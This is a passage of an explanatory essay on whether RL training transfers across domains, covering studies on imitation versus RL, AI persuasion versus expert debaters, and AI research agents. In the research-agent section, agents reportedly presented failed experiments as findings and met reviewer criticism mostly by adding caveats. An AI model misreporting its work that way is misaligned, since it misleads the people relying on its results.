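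Other studies conflict on whether imitation or RL works better. *DeReason* (2026) reports that imitation beat RL on identical problems as the amount of data grew, both in mathematics and in science and engineering. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), imitating a stronger model's answers lowered a model's score on the 2024 AIME from 35.7% to 31.8%, while RL with a learned verifier raised it to 39.3%. Transfer therefore seems to depend at least as much on the training data as on whether the model is trained with RL.

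### Where the gains stop

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 publicly available models with the versions from before their RL training. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 percentage points in the fields covered by that training and fell by an average of 3.2 points in other fields. Individual results in those other fields ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24.

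Because those models differed in many ways, Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems of a different kind. The copy trained on mathematics also improved at programming, but its scores fell on a group of tests covering law, finance, medicine and fact-checking. The gap between mathematics and everything else widened during training, then levelled off. The copy trained on questions from other subjects got better at mathematics but worse on the same group of tests. Hu and colleagues explain this by saying that legal, medical and financial questions have too little in common for practice on some to help with the rest.

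Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, chose four fields in which a program can check every answer. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 problems from one field at a time and tested it on all four. The table gives the gains in percentage points:

| Practised on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
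| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

The logic problems are about an island where some people always tell the truth and others always lie. Practice on them raised the model's score from 21% to 98%, while practice in mathematics raised it only to 30%. But practice in logic improved the model's mathematics almost as much as practice in mathematics did. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had already seen so much mathematics in pretraining that almost any practice could help it use what it had learned.

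*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports the same division across six fields. Models improved at mathematics, programming and science after training in other fields, but they needed direct training to improve at logic, simulation and questions about tables. This counts against the broad argument, because transfer was weakest where the models had the most left to learn.

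A single language model can learn several fields, an advantage over a set of separately trained AlphaZeros, but the order of training can matter. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38% to 25%. Training on mathematics, science and logic together avoided this and gave scores of 80%, 40% and 95% respectively, close to or better than those from training on each alone. Developers can therefore cover many fields with one model even if skills transfer little between them, provided each field has a usable reward.

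### Persuasion and research

Persuasion has no answer key, but language models are already better at it than highly skilled people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments by the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities. People rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more.

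In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI system gave 21 pence more than people who had chatted about something unrelated, while those who had talked to a professional fundraiser gave 7 pence more.

The AI systems seem to have won mainly through volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had since had about eight hours of coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how far opinions moved, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Five to ten months later, the shift in opinion produced by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

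These results show that a model can outperform experts at a task that has no exact check, but they are weak evidence that skill carries over from checkable tasks. Models learn a huge number of facts in pretraining and computers make them fast, so they may not have needed practice in mathematics or code. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't compare models before and after such practice.

The evidence from open-ended research is less flattering. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave it to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers.

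The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their initial hypotheses resembled the authors'. But the authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, inconclusive tests and presented the failures as findings. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

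Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all the same problems, so neither Opus nor its software was the only cause. Kirgis and colleagues haven't yet tested newer models.

### Three explanations of uneven ability

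A model might do worse in law or research than in mathematics for several reasons, and each predicts something different:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The training signal is weaker | With the same practice tasks, a better reward improves the skill |
| The measurement is weaker | A better test makes the gap shrink or disappear |
| The skill shares few parts with mathematics or code | Practice in mathematics helps little, even if the other field has an exact reward and an exact test |

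Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, offer the clearest test of the training signal, because they varied the practice tasks and the reward separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time. The reward came either from checking the final answer or from a reward model. A judge model then compared the trained model's replies to open-ended requests with those of a reference model. The original model won 4.3% of these comparisons. After training, the figures were:

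| Practice tasks | Final answer checked | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 29.9% | 34.3% |
| Questions from many subjects | 35.1% | 47.8% |
| Open-ended requests | – | 61.2% |

On questions from many subjects, changing only the reward, to a reward model, added 12.7 points, so part of the gap comes from a weak signal. The same change added only 4.4 points on mathematics problems, since there is little to reward in a solution besides its correctness. With the reward model, switching from mathematics to open-ended requests added another 27 points, so a better reward also needs suitable tasks. More checkable questions didn't make up for the lack of such tasks, as another model had practised on 46 times as many and had a win rate of only 30.3%.

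The reward model and the judge may share preferences that people don't have, as can happen in training with rubrics, so the 61.2% could overstate the improvement. Yin and colleagues found that a large gap remained on a second test that discounts length and formatting. Practice on open-ended requests also raised the score on a programming test from 58.5% to 82.3%, almost exactly as much as practice in mathematics did. In this experiment, skill transferred more strongly from open-ended tasks to checkable ones than from checkable tasks to open-ended ones, which is the transfer the broad argument depends on.

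Weak measurement can hide progress. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a test of 12 models from a three-year period on the same research-reproduction task. An ability that seemed to appear suddenly had improved steadily when measured on a finer scale. Many measures also lean towards mathematics, including the four that Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses to track progress, one of which consists entirely of mathematics problems.

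Measurement can also exaggerate transfer. The science test in Yang and colleagues' experiment is multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The original model scored around 10%, presumably because it often failed to give a usable answer. Practice in mathematics raised the score to 19.6%, which is still worse than guessing and doesn't show that the model learned any science.

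The logic problems are the best evidence that some skills share few parts with mathematics. The model could evidently learn the skill, since direct practice took it to 98%, but practice in mathematics left it at 30%. A weak signal or weak measurement can't explain the low score, because both the reward and the test were exact. It may also be a mistake to divide skills by field. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) reports that, within mathematics, a shared way of reasoning matters more for transfer than a shared subject. On that view, practice in mathematics might help with legal work that involves following a chain of definitions, but not with guessing what a judge will find reasonable.

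The research agents' failures are harder to explain. Measurement is probably not the main reason, because experts who knew the questions well found serious faults in the agents' work, although two grades can't show whether agents are improving. The agents may lack the necessary skills, since contest problems and programs with ready-made tests give little practice in telling a failed idea from an experiment that was too small.

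Another possible cause is the training signal, since research has no answer key. The agents' own AI reviewers never accepted a draft and found many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could provide a reward for RL. They can't tell whether theirs was reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times.
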